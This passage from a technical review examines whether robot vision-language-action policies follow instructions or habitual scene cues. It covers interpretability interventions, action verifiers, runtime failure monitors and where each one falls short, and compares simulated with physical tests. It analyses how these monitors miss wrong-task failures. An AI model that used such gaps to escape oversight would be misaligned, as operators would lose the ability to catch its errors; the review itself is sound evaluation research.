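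The Long results show that a drop in success after masking does not always mean the masked connection is essential. Blocking attention between image and instruction reduced success to zero, but blocking the direct pathway as well brought it back to 71.5%. This is almost identical to the 71.6% that Fang and colleagues measured when they gave π0.5 no instruction. The first mask had probably left the instruction tokens in a state unlike anything in training, and these tokens disrupted the action until the second mask hid them.

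OpenVLA's results are ambiguous in the same way. Blocking attention from its actions to the text reduced success to zero in all four suites, even where the scene reveals the task. The policy may need the instruction, or the blocking may have broken the policy. The blocked text also included the fixed wording that surrounds every OpenVLA instruction. Shi and colleagues caution that blocking a pathway can test only whether it is necessary under that particular intervention, and that the resulting failures may differ from natural ones.

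Damage is a less convincing explanation for Zhang and colleagues' results. The direct cut improved performance on moved objects, which random damage would probably not do. The image-mediated cut reduced reaches for moved objects to zero, but the arm still reached the object in 213 of 250 familiar episodes under the same cut, so it had not stopped working. Hiding only the requested object's name from the image tokens, a much smaller change, also reduced reaches for moved objects to zero.

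The two pathways are not completely separate, though, because the instruction tokens already contain information from the image by the time the action tokens attend to them. The experiment also covered only five simulated tasks with one robot arm.

### Replacing information instead of removing it

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching, which copies vectors from one run into another. The network produced these vectors itself, but their combination with the second run's activations may still be unusual.

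In one comparison, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The copied vectors come from a run in which the objects are swapped and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is on the left in both runs. If the copied vectors contain the *identity* of the requested object, the arm should now go right, to the banana, but if they contain the target's *location*, it should still go left.

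In early layers, copying the vector for the object's name tended to send the arm to the banana. In deeper layers, copying text vectors made little difference in this comparison, but it redirected the arm when the two runs had different target locations. The network had apparently converted the object's name into a location by then. In π0.5, image tokens also carried this location, which agrees with the results of the pathway cuts.

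Swann and colleagues scored how far each replacement moved the planned trajectory towards the one the model would produce if asked for the other object. If *o* is the original trajectory, *p* the trajectory after the replacement and *r* the reference, the score is:

E = (p − o) · (r − o) / |r − o|²

A score of 0 means no movement in that direction, and 1 means the full distance. In π0.5, replacing the information that three neighbouring layers passed to the action tokens gave a score above 0.7.

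The score is relative to the model's own response to a new instruction, so a model that barely changed its movement when asked for a different object could still score 1. A high score therefore shows where the instruction has its effect, not how well the model follows it. The patching also covered only the first moment of each episode, 13 pairs of objects and two locations. Three layers were evidently enough for whole tasks, though, because in a later check on a physical robot, π0.5 completed 67 of 100 trials when its actions could draw on only three layers, compared with 64 when they could draw on all 18.

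The size of a change in a model's internal vectors is a poor guide to its effect on the model's actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and then patched the parts of the networks that generate actions. In GR00T, reversing words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on the action, although the overall pattern of internal vectors changed comparatively little. Because they measured each effect by comparing the predicted action with the original demonstration, the result shows that direction words influence GR00T's actions, but not whether GR00T would obey the reversed instruction.

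### Tracing a visual cue and making it less useful

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, studied policies trained on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, much as Xing and colleagues had done with π0. They then swapped the camera positions. To measure whether a policy was following the instruction or the camera cue, they compared its action vectors with the average vectors for the two original pairings:

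margin = (distance to the instructed task's average − distance to the cue's average) / distance between the averages

A positive margin means the vectors are closer to those for the task the camera position suggests. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, a higher margin went with a higher rate of attempting the wrong task (rank correlation 0.83).

Gerigk and colleagues then blocked attention to the image or the instruction, one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. Information from the image pushed the action vectors towards the cue in early layers. In SmolVLA, language pushed them back in later layers. In models more prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or even in the wrong direction. Blocking these connections changed the vectors, but they did not run the robot with the connections blocked.

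Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to identify the task from the image features, while training the image-processing part of the network to make this harder. The image becomes a less stable guide to the task, so the instruction becomes easier to use than the image. The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs in simulation.

| Policy | Success, cameras swapped | Attempted the cue's task | Success, original pairings |
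|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |

For π0.5, scrubbing failed in one of the three runs, in which the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. SmolVLA had not been attempting the wrong task before scrubbing, so its gain must have another cause. The gains may also be somewhat overstated, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its success on the swapped pairings.

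Scrubbing also worked on a physical robot that had to put a cup on the left or right. In training, the cup's colour and a background towel both indicated the correct side. A variant of SmolVLA always followed these cues when they conflicted with the instruction. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all 40 such trials, although this result comes from a single training run.

Probes could still identify the task from the image features after scrubbing. Even policies that had stopped following the cue still represented it, so a probe for the cue could not have shown which policies were taking the shortcut.

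Penalizing attention to the image was less reliable. Gerigk and colleagues trained some policies with this penalty and measured how much of the difference between the two tasks' action vectors came from the instruction rather than the camera cue. The penalty raised the instruction's share above 90% in every model tested, but with the cameras swapped, π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of episodes and π0.5 in 79%. Even a measure taken from the action vectors can therefore be misleading about what the robot will do.

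### What this means for matching tasks

A matching output is much like a probe trained together with the agent. With either, the agent's actions may still depend on something else, as in the two-part encoder described earlier.

π0.5 shows that a similar split can arise in a trained policy. Its name attention often finds the moved object while its arm goes to the old place. A matching output that used the same image features could correctly reject that movement, and the arm would make it anyway. None of these studies added a matching output to a policy, so this is an inference from the pathway experiments.

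The split in π0.5 is only partial, which supports matching tasks. The location π0.5 found accounted for all 29 reaches to moved objects, and amplifying that information produced many more such reaches. In a network like this, a correct judgement is some evidence that the same information affects the action. The evidence would be much weaker in π0, where neither cut revealed a useful representation of the moved object's location.

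A tester could measure the connection directly in a navigation agent with a matching output. At one of NavBind's forks, the tester would run the agent under both instructions, then copy the features that the matching output uses from one run into the other. If the matching output's judgement switched to the other branch but the agent's action stayed the same, the agent would not be using those features to choose its route. If the action switched too, the features would have a causal effect on it. The tester would need to repeat this at many forks, including ones where the instruction conflicts with the route the agent usually takes.

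## Verifiers and alarms while the robot is running

Copying features from one run into another is a laboratory test, because it needs two matched runs and access to the policy's internals. Two kinds of system can check a robot while it works. A verifier scores several candidate actions so the robot can carry out the best one. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when the policy seems to be failing.

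A verifier or an alarm needs information about the right task to catch a robot arm that is competently doing the wrong one. A detector that receives only images and movements gives an episode the same score whether the instruction was to fetch the soup or the milk. It therefore matters whether the system receives the instruction as an input and whether the labels it was trained on depend on that instruction.

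### Choosing among candidate actions

Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, built a verifier called CoVer. It scores how well a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, fits the camera image and the instruction. Because VLAs are sensitive to wording, the method also tries several versions of the instruction:

1. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model looks at the scene and rewords the instruction in eight ways, which takes about 11 seconds.
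2. The policy samples five action chunks for each wording, giving 40 candidates.
3. CoVer scores every chunk against the user's original instruction.
4. The system averages the scores for each wording and picks the wording with the highest average.
5. The robot carries out the best chunk for that wording, and the process repeats from step 2.

In a made-up example with three chunks per wording, wording A's chunks score 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, and wording B's score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. Wording A has the higher average, 0.32 against 0.25, so the robot carries out A's top chunk, which scored 0.34. Averaging protects against one overrated chunk, but it can also discard the only good one.

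CoVer learned from BridgeData V2 recordings, with extra machine-written wordings of each instruction. One encoder turns the image and instruction into a vector, *f*, and another turns the recent and coming actions into a vector, *a*. Their dot product is the score. Within a batch of examples, the loss for example *i* is:

loss = −log[ exp(fᵢ · aᵢ) / sum over examples j of exp(fᵢ · aⱼ) ]

A second term compares each set of actions with all the image-instruction pairs in the same way. In this matching task, every negative pair combines a scene and its own instruction with actions from another example. CoVer can often reject such a pair without using the instruction, because the actions do not suit the scene.

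An ideal model trained this way would learn the following score, apart from a constant:

log[p(a | v, ℓ) / p(a)] = log[p(a | v) / p(a)] + log[p(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)]

The first term on the right measures how well the actions suit the scene, and the second measures what the instruction adds. The average of the second term is I(a; ℓ | v), which is zero when the scene determines the instruction. In a kitchen with only one chore, the instruction would help the verifier no more than it helped the policy. The instruction probably does add information in BridgeData V2, since the policy that Lian and colleagues trained on it and one other dataset reached a lower loss with language than without.

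Kwok and colleagues tested CoVer in SimplerEnv with deliberately awkward rewordings of the instructions. The table gives average success in per cent.

| Policy | Familiar tasks | New objects and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| π0 retrained on reworded instructions | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Retrained π0 with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

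The policy that had both retraining and CoVer produced the gains of 22 and 13 points over retraining that the abstract reports. Using CoVer instead of retraining gained 13 and 12 points, and training CoVer took about a quarter of the computation. With π0.5 on PolaRiS, a harder benchmark, CoVer raised success from 3.8% to 13.1%.

Some of the gain may come from the rewordings. The largest improvement, from 6% to 51%, was on a task with a blue Red Bull can, where policies often take a red Coke can instead because of the word "red". Several rewordings call the target "the blue can", which removes the confusion before CoVer scores anything. The random-rewording control used only "Put the energy drink on the large plate" for this task and scored 1%. Running π0 with a "blue can" wording alone would show how much the verifier contributes.

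The zucchini task suggests that the verifier does contribute. Success rose from 30% to 41% even though three of the eight rewordings of the instruction wrongly named a plate instead of a cloth. CoVer scores chunks against the original instruction, so it could have avoided choosing chunks generated from those three rewordings.

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether CoVer could distinguish recorded actions from randomly sampled ones. Its precision was 0.765 and its recall was 0.780. A random action may be wrong for the scene under any instruction, so this check does not show that CoVer uses the instruction. Actions for a different task in the same scene would be a better test.

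A verifier can also only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If 1% of a policy's chunks head for the requested object and the samples are independent, 40 candidates have only a 33% chance of including at least one. At 10%, the chance is 99%. OpenVLA-OFT nearly always reached for the habitual object in LIBERO-CF, so its samples might not include a better option for the verifier to choose.

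### What verifiers inherit from demonstrations

Some verifiers learn to prefer candidates that are close to a recorded action. RoboMonkey, an earlier verifier with seven billion parameters, learned from preferences between sampled actions, and two later systems build on it. Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026), in *Verify, Act, Distill*, sampled eight candidates at each recorded state and measured the distance, *d*, between each candidate's first ten steps and the recorded ones. The verifier gives each candidate a score, *s*, and training pushes the closer candidate's score above the other's:

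loss = −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), whenever dᵢ < dⱼ

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The verifier's listed inputs are features from two camera images and the candidate action, but not the instruction. *E-TTS* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) labelled 90,000 pairs of actions using a similar distance, but its verifier does receive the instruction.

A verifier that receives the instruction may still ignore it. Suppose the recordings from one scene all show the arm taking the soup. A candidate movement that ends 1 cm from the recorded one is labelled better than one that ends 20 cm away, near the milk. That label is right for "pick up the soup", but every label in this scene favours the soup, so the verifier can get them all right without using the words. If someone then asks for the milk, the verifier may choose the most soup-like candidate even when a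 third of the candidates head for the milk. The robot would then follow the instruction less often than if it picked a candidate at random.

Success rates cannot show whether this happens. Hiratsuka and colleagues raised the average success of a partly trained SmolVLA on LIBERO from 54.1% to 76.4% by executing a weighted average of the eight candidates. On LIBERO-Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task at the start, success rose from 61.0% to 86.8%. If the verifier has no access to the instruction, most of that gain must come from better movements rather than a better choice of task.

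They then retrained the policy on the averaged movements from successful episodes, and it reached 70.6% without the verifier. Keeping only successes would remove episodes in which the arm did the wrong task. But if a scene only ever has one task, the habitual movement always counts as a success, so retraining could strengthen the habit.

Ye and colleagues add a second verifier for policies that produce intermediate reasoning, such as a written subtask, before acting. A general vision-language model scores this reasoning without further training, and the system multiplies that score by the action verifier's. Because this model was not trained on the robot demonstrations, it should be less biased toward the task usually done in a familiar scene. It could reject the plan "pick up the soup" when the instruction is to pick up the milk. But a policy can write the right plan and still make the wrong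 movement, just as π0.5 can locate an object and reach elsewhere.

*VeriSpace* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives its verifier a depth map as well as the image, instruction and candidate action. The verifier reasons about the relevant objects and whether the action would bring the scene closer to the goal, then scores the action. It learns from pairs of actions in which one makes better progress than the other. Progress towards the requested goal is a more relevant label than closeness to a recording, but the pairs would still need to include different goals in the same scene. VeriSpace raised OpenVLA's success in SimplerEnv by 18 points, which could reflect better geometry as much as better use of the instruction.

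A low success rate can be just as ambiguous. Kwok and colleagues found that RoboMonkey lowered π0's success rate on the familiar tasks from 41.5% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to RoboMonkey being trained on OpenVLA's actions and to it choosing one step at a time, which breaks up π0's action chunks.

### Sentinel's two detectors

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, looks for erratic behaviour and for lack of progress. The detector for erratic behaviour, called STAC, uses the fact that policies often plan further ahead than they act. If a policy plans ten steps and carries out four before planning again, the last six steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first six of the new one. STAC samples many plans each time, measures the statistical distance, *D*, between the old and new versions of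 the overlapping steps, and adds up the distances:

score = sum over planning points of D(old plan, new plan)

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that 95% of successful runs stayed below. For new runs under the same conditions, this keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%.

STAC does not receive the instruction, and its score stays low when an arm heads steadily for the wrong object, because the arm's plans are consistent. The other detector, a vision-language model, is meant for such cases. Agia and colleagues give the example of a robot confidently putting an object in the wrong place. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing.

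GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues argue that a robot that fails to make progress does not need urgent intervention, but one that does the wrong task sometimes does. Kwok and colleagues describe a robot that should put a plastic container in a drawer but puts it in the oven.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives the full results. In a simulated box-closing task where the robots mostly failed erratically, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successes. The vision-language model caught 77% of failures and raised false alarms on 9% of successes. In tests where the robots mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC caught only 44% of failures. Together the detectors caught 93% of those failures, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

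On a physical robot that had to push a chair into place, the combined system caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could still be about 70%.

### Cameras, outcomes and internal features

Later monitors use other inputs and labels. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to report the current phase of a task, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is complete. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of failure from the current image and a prediction of what the proposed actions will lead to. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal vectors instead, as does MIND, the monitor that Ahmed and colleagues built from their sparse features.

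| Monitor | Inputs | Is the instruction an input? | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's STAC | The policy's sampled actions | No | Successful runs, to set the threshold |
| Sentinel's vision-language model | Video, task description, time | Yes | None |
| RoboMonitor | Camera images, instruction | Yes | Phase, failure, completion |
| ReAP | Camera images, proposed actions | No | Whether each episode succeeded |
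| Progress Probes | The policy's internal vectors | Only through the policy | Time left in successful demonstrations |
| MIND | The policy's internal features | Only through the policy | Successful and failed episodes |

RoboMonitor could use the instruction, but its training may not require it to. Its four tasks (packing reels, inserting electronic components, sorting tools and moving objects with a humanoid) involve such different objects and robots that the images alone are probably enough to identify the task.

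ReAP labels every moment of a successful episode 0 and raises the label from 0 to 1 over a failed one. Because it never receives the instruction, it has to learn from the images what success looks like in each scene. In the soup scene, it might raise an alarm when the arm correctly fetches the milk and raise none when it takes the soup by mistake. Liu and colleagues' first results include no such test.

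A progress probe estimates the share of the task that remains by taking a weighted sum of π0.5's internal vectors. The monitor compares this estimate with the time that successful demonstrations take:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − elapsed time / average length of a success)

Suppose successes last 100 steps on average. At step 60, a robot should have 0.40 of the task left. If an arm is stuck trying to grasp a bowl and the probe estimates 0.75, the score is the difference, 0.35, which may be high enough for an alarm. If the arm has smoothly picked up the wrong bowl and the probe estimates 0.42, the score is only 0.02. The probe could do better, because π0.5's internal vectors also contain the name of the requested object. But the probe learned only from demonstrations in which the movement matched the instruction, so its training didn't teach it to compare them.

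MIND tracks features with names such as "gripper near the bowl" and "bowl grasped". It records how long and how often each feature is active and combines these records into a failure score. It could plausibly detect a wrong-object grasp, because "bowl grasped" might stay inactive when the arm picks up a cup. This would work only if the feature responds to holding the bowl in particular, rather than to holding any object.

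The next table gives the main detection results for these systems. Ahmed and colleagues' physical result comes from the best of several versions of their monitor.

| Monitor and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor, physical reel packing | 15 of 18 | None in 40 trials | Not given |
| RoboMonitor, simulated tool sorting | 11 of 12 | None in 40 trials | Not given |
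| Progress Probes, simulation | 64% | 5% | On average, 60% of the way through the episode |
| MIND, π0.5 in simulation | 99% | 3% | Median of 10 steps after the failure began |
| MIND, physical pot and lid | 8 of 11 | 1 | Median of 2 seconds before the operator stopped the arm |

RoboMonitor raised no false alarms in 80 trials, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. ReAP reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. For π0 on LIBERO's long tasks, balanced accuracy was 86.5%. The first alarm came on average 40% of the way through a failed episode, counting missed failures as 100%.

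These figures do not carry over well between settings. In simulation tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, STAC had an AUC of 0.48 at separating failed episodes from successful ones, which is no better than guessing. Their own probes scored 0.91 on the same episodes. The probes averaged 0.78 at identifying the failed moments on a physical robot, but scored only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans may hardly change the policy's internal vectors.

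### Slips, stalls and wrong tasks

A high detection rate is evidence about wrong-task failures only if the test included such failures. Agia caused failures by changing the size, shape or position of objects. Each policy had been trained for a single task, so it could not fail by competently carrying out a different instruction.

RoboMonitor's 30 failures during operation came from packing reels and sorting tools, but Ajith and colleagues do not count them by type. Bhardwaj and colleagues list poor language grounding among the ways VLAs fail, but do not report how many of their test failures were of that kind. Their physical tasks mostly require care, such as moving an open bag of candy without spilling it. Ahmed and colleagues made π0.5 fail in simulation by moving and rotating objects, and their explanations of failures on the physical robot concern missed grasps and placements.

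The detection rates for Sentinel therefore include no wrong-task failures, and those for RoboMonitor and Progress Probes include an unknown number. The most relevant figure is Sentinel's 93% detection rate for consistent failures, because the robot at least behaved steadily in them. However, it is easier to recognise that a box is still open than that the arm has neatly put away the wrong object.

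### When most alarms are false

Wrong-task failures may be much rarer in ordinary use than failures are in tests, so most alarms could be false. Most of IEDL's flags on real navigation data were false alarms.

As an illustration with assumed figures, suppose a policy follows a proxy to the wrong task in 2% of episodes. The monitor catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 episodes:

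- 20 are proxy-driven, and the monitor catches 18 of them.
- 980 are not, and the monitor raises an alarm in 98 of them.

Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 15%, come from proxy-driven episodes. That share would rise to 38% if the false-alarm rate fell to 3%, and to 65% if the rate fell to 1%.

Some of the 98 other alarms might be useful, because the robot may have dropped something. But an operator who wants to know whether the policy follows instructions would need to review each alarm to tell slips from attempts at the wrong task.

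The illustration also assumes, generously, that the monitor detects proxy-driven episodes as well as it detects failures in general. If it caught 90% of slips but only 10% of proxy-driven episodes, it would catch 2 of the 20 proxy-driven episodes. With the same 98 other alarms, only 2% of alarms would come from proxy-driven episodes. That is the same as their share of all episodes, so an alarm would not make a proxy any more likely.

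False-alarm rates must also be measured per episode. RoboMonitor takes about 0.2 seconds per check, so it could make 300 checks in a minute. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of one-minute episodes would have at least one. Successive images are similar, so the real figure would be lower. MIND reduces the problem by raising an alarm only after its score has stayed high for several frames in a row.

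### Swapping the instruction on a recorded episode

A tester can check a monitor directly by having it score the same recorded episode under a different instruction and seeing whether the monitor's score changes. The recorded scene must allow both tasks. The tester also needs a recording of each task, for the same reason that NavBind scores both branches of a fork.

In this made-up example, a higher score means that the monitor considers failure more likely:

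| Recording | Instruction: soup | Instruction: milk |
|---|---|---|
| The arm takes the soup | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| The arm takes the milk | 0.70 | 0.75 |

When the instruction is to take the soup, the monitor correctly accepts the soup recording and rejects the milk recording. But swapping to the wrong instruction raises the score by 0.05 for the soup recording and lowers it by 0.05 for the milk recording, so the average effect is zero. The monitor has learned that taking the milk is unusual in this scene, regardless of the instruction.

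The tester should also reword the correct instruction and check that the score stays about the same. Without this check, a monitor that reacts to any unfamiliar sentence could seem to be comparing the sentence with the movement. While the arm is still moving towards both objects, the recording fits either instruction, so the scores should differ only once the arm is clearly moving towards one of them.

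Changing the instruction for a recorded run cannot change the output of STAC or ReAP, because neither receives the instruction and the recorded actions stay the same. To test a monitor that reads the policy's internal vectors, the tester would have to run the recorded images through the policy again with the new instruction. The same test works for a verifier if the tester keeps the image and candidate action fixed.

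The published evaluations of CoVer, RoboMonitor and Progress Probes do not include this test. The closest example discussed here is Zhao and colleagues' 2021 navigation matcher, which mostly detected only the kinds of altered instruction it had trained on. A monitor could have the same weakness, so the test should use pairs of tasks that the monitor did not see in training.

### When the proxy and the instruction agree

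A monitor that uses only the instruction, images and actions cannot detect that a policy is following a proxy in a non-distinguishing situation, such as a request for the stove in the stove kitchen. A faithful policy and one that always chooses the stove can produce the same inputs to the monitor, and when they do, it must raise alarms at the same rate for both.

Improving the monitor's accuracy on other failures would not help. In the base-rate example, if all the episodes were of this kind, the detection rate would equal the false-alarm rate, so the chance of a proxy would still be 2% after an alarm.

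A monitor that reads internal features could in principle do better, because two policies can produce the same movement for different reasons. But Progress Probes and MIND learn from successful episodes, and an episode is labeled a success even when the robot followed a proxy that happened to give the right result. Monitors trained on those labels would learn to treat such episodes as normal.

Better labels could come from episodes in which the instruction conflicts with the habit, such as a request for the drawer in the stove kitchen. Researchers could train a monitor on these episodes to recognise the internal features that precede the wrong choice. Before applying it to ordinary requests for the stove, they would have to intervene on those features to check that the policy chooses in the same way when the habit and the instruction agree.

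## How simulated results compare with physical and deployed robots

Most tests in which an instruction conflicts with a robot's habit have so far taken place in simulators. Simulator errors could make proxy-following look more or less common than it is.

### What simulators allow and what they distort

A simulator can restore a scene exactly, so that two runs differ only in the instruction, and it can do this thousands of times. LIBERO-CF uses 2,500 episodes per policy. The simulator also tracks every object's position and can record which one the gripper touched.

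Physical trials have none of these advantages. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that each attempt uses up time and equipment, and that someone often has to reset the scene. They add that a record of a missed grasp doesn't show why it was missed. Glossop and colleagues took 21 hours to run a little over 600 navigation trials. However, a simulator needs a programmed rule for every behaviour it scores, and a rule for "move along the bushes" is hard to write, although a person watching the robot can easily judge whether it did so.

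Some features of simulated benchmarks would exaggerate proxy-following. Researchers usually fine-tune a policy on a few layouts, often with one task each, and then test it in the same layouts. This training builds a strong habit of doing each layout's usual task, and a robot trained in many different homes might have a weaker one. Unrealistic images could increase the exaggeration, because a policy that fails to recognise an object named in the instruction, such as milk, has to rely mostly on habit.

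Other features of simulation would hide an agent's reliance on proxies. On an ordinary benchmark, every reset returns the objects to positions where a memorised movement still works. Simulated scenes also contain few of the accidental cues found in real recordings, where the time of day or a towel in the background may happen to coincide with one task.

Simplified contact probably affects whether an arm completes a task more than which object it chooses. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran π0-FAST on a physical arm and replaced either the movements or the camera images with simulated ones. Simulated physics with real images caused no drop in performance, but simulated images with real physics lowered it by about 25% across three tasks. The benchmark's tasks mostly involve rigid objects, so physics might matter more for cloth or liquids.

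### Whether simulated and physical rankings agree

PolaRiS turns a short video of a real scene into a simulated copy. The team built copies of six scenes and ran each policy 20 times per scene on a physical arm and 50 times in simulation. They scored progress from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as reaching the object and lifting it. The correlation between simulated and physical scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

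LIBERO scores did not predict physical performance well. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but some did well on the physical arm and others badly.

Two things limit the PolaRiS result. First, each correlation is based on only a handful of policies. With five policies, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. The agreement across six scenes makes the result more convincing, but every scene uses the same policies. Second, the simulated tests use a slightly retrained copy of each policy. Without this retraining, which used about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately.

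For the present question, the main gap is that every scene has only one instruction. Two policies can have the same ranking in simulation and reality on that instruction and still differ completely in how they respond to another. In this made-up example, the figures are success rates in per cent:

| Policy | Usual instruction, simulated | Usual instruction, physical | New instruction, simulated | New instruction, physical |
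|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The correlation is 1 for the usual instruction and −1 for the new one, so testing only the usual instruction would show perfect agreement.

SIMPLER, the project behind the SimplerEnv simulator, made the same kind of comparison earlier. According to Jain and colleagues, its simulated results correlate poorly with the physical performance of recent general-purpose policies. It also cannot test policies that use a wrist camera, because it pastes simulated objects onto a fixed background photograph.

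*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tested policies only on physical robots. Evaluators at seven universities set up any scene they liked, wrote an instruction and ran two policies without knowing which was which. They scored each policy's progress and chose the better one. After making 612 of these comparisons, the evaluators ran the other five policies on the same tasks, for 4,284 episodes in all. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched the full results better than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. PolaRiS scores had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's.

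The RoboArena ranking comes from a model of the evaluators' preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over task groups t of ν(t) × σ(θ(A) + ψ(A, t) − τ(t)) × [1 − σ(θ(B) + ψ(B, t) − τ(t))]

Here θ is a policy's overall ability, τ is the difficulty of a group of tasks, ψ is how well the policy suits that group, ν is the group's share of all tasks, and σ is again the logistic function. Each term is roughly the chance that policy A completes the task and policy B does not. A policy that grasps well but often picks the wrong object could therefore have the same θ as one that picks the right object but drops it.

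Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. An evaluator could still test directly whether a policy follows instructions by running it twice in the same scene with a different instruction each time.

None of these correlations measures how well simulation and hardware agree on instruction following. To measure that, researchers would have to give each policy two feasible instructions in every paired scene, count how often it carries out the right one, and compare those counts between simulation and hardware.

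### New instructions on a physical arm

The closest available comparison comes from Fang and colleagues, who tested π0.5 on a physical arm as well as on LIBERO-CF. They built six scenes with three possible tasks each and trained the policy on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and a single demonstration of each alternative, except in the scene with a Rubik's cube and a small basketball, where the alternatives had none. They randomized the objects' positions and ran 10 trials per instruction, with and without counterfactual action guidance, which used the separate model trained without language.

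They report that guidance raised the grounding rate by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average across all 18 instructions, including the six familiar ones, on which π0.5 already did well. The next table covers only the 12 unfamiliar instructions, with 20 trials per scene for each version of the policy.

| Scene | Went for the right target: without → with guidance | Completed the task: without → with guidance |
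|---|---|---|
| Coke, Sprite or Fanta | 19 → 20 | 12 → 15 |
| Tape, mustard or Pringles | 14 → 20 | 5 → 10 |
| Middle, left or right cup | 5 → 7 | 4 → 7 |
| Can on the table, plate or bowl | 13 → 13 | 10 → 13 |
| Stack the cup, or put it on a plate or in a basket | 17 → 19 | 4 → 13 |
| Cup, cube or basketball | 13 → 17 | 11 → 15 |
| Total out of 120 | 81 → 96 | 46 → 73 |

The gains are larger on these instructions, at 12.5 points for choosing the right target and 22.5 points for success. If the trials are independent, the 95% intervals are about 1 to 24 points for target choice and 10 to 35 points for success.

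Choosing the right target more often explains only part of the rise in success. Without guidance, the arm completed 57% of the tasks in which it chose the right target. At that rate, 15 more correct choices would have added 8 or 9 successes, but successes rose by 27. Guidance must also have helped the arm finish tasks, most clearly in the scene with the plate and basket. Perhaps the unguided arm wavered between the two destinations.

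The correct target was much harder to find when the instruction identified it by position. When told to take the left or right of three identical cups, π0.5 took the middle one in 15 of 20 trials, and guidance reduced this only to 12.

In a separate test with longer tasks, the familiar instruction was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to move only the apple, π0.5 also moved the banana in 8 of 10 trials without guidance and in 3 with guidance. A grounding rate would count all of these failures as faithful because the gripper touched the apple.

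π0.5 followed new instructions far more often here than in simulation. It went for the right target in 68% of trials and the habitual one in 20%, compared with 31% and 66% on LIBERO-CF. This might mean that the simulated benchmark exaggerates the problem, but the two tests also used different tasks and different training. The physical policy had already learned from recordings made with the same type of arm, and most of the alternatives had a demonstration.

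Even one more demonstration per task made a large difference. On four of the unfamiliar tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one per task and 22 with two. With guidance, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30. Starting from one demonstration, adding a second therefore helped about as much as adding guidance. On hardware as much as in a simulator, the strength of the habit depends on the testers' choices, such as how many demonstrations to provide.

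### Physical navigation

Glossop and colleagues tested whether their method, CAST, makes a wheeled robot follow instructions better. CAST uses a vision-language model to suggest what else the robot could have done at points in a recording, then generates short movements to match. Human judges found about 70% of these added labels correct. The researchers compared a policy trained with the added labels to one of the same design trained without them.

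Testers gave the robot 27 instructions in office hallways, a kitchen area and a park, and ran five trials of each. The policy trained with CAST succeeded in 68 of the 135 trials and the standard policy in 23. The gap is 33 percentage points, although the paper's text gives it as 27. For instructions to go to an object, the testers placed objects on both sides of the starting point so that a robot that always went the same way could not do well.

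Eight of the instructions form four pairs that differ only in "left" or "right", such as the two sides of a chair. These pairs come closest to a test with counterfactual instructions, and the gap on them is smaller, at 19 successes against 12 in 40 trials each. The standard policy went to the requested side of a pillar in all ten trials, while the CAST policy did so in two. Glossop and colleagues describe the standard policy as largely ignoring language, which seems too strong for the pillar trials.

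When a person walked in front of the robot, a condition most simulated tests leave out, the CAST policy's success on six tasks fell from 63% to about 40%, often because the robot avoided the person and then did not return to its task. Someone who saw only the end of such a trial might conclude that the robot had ignored the instruction.

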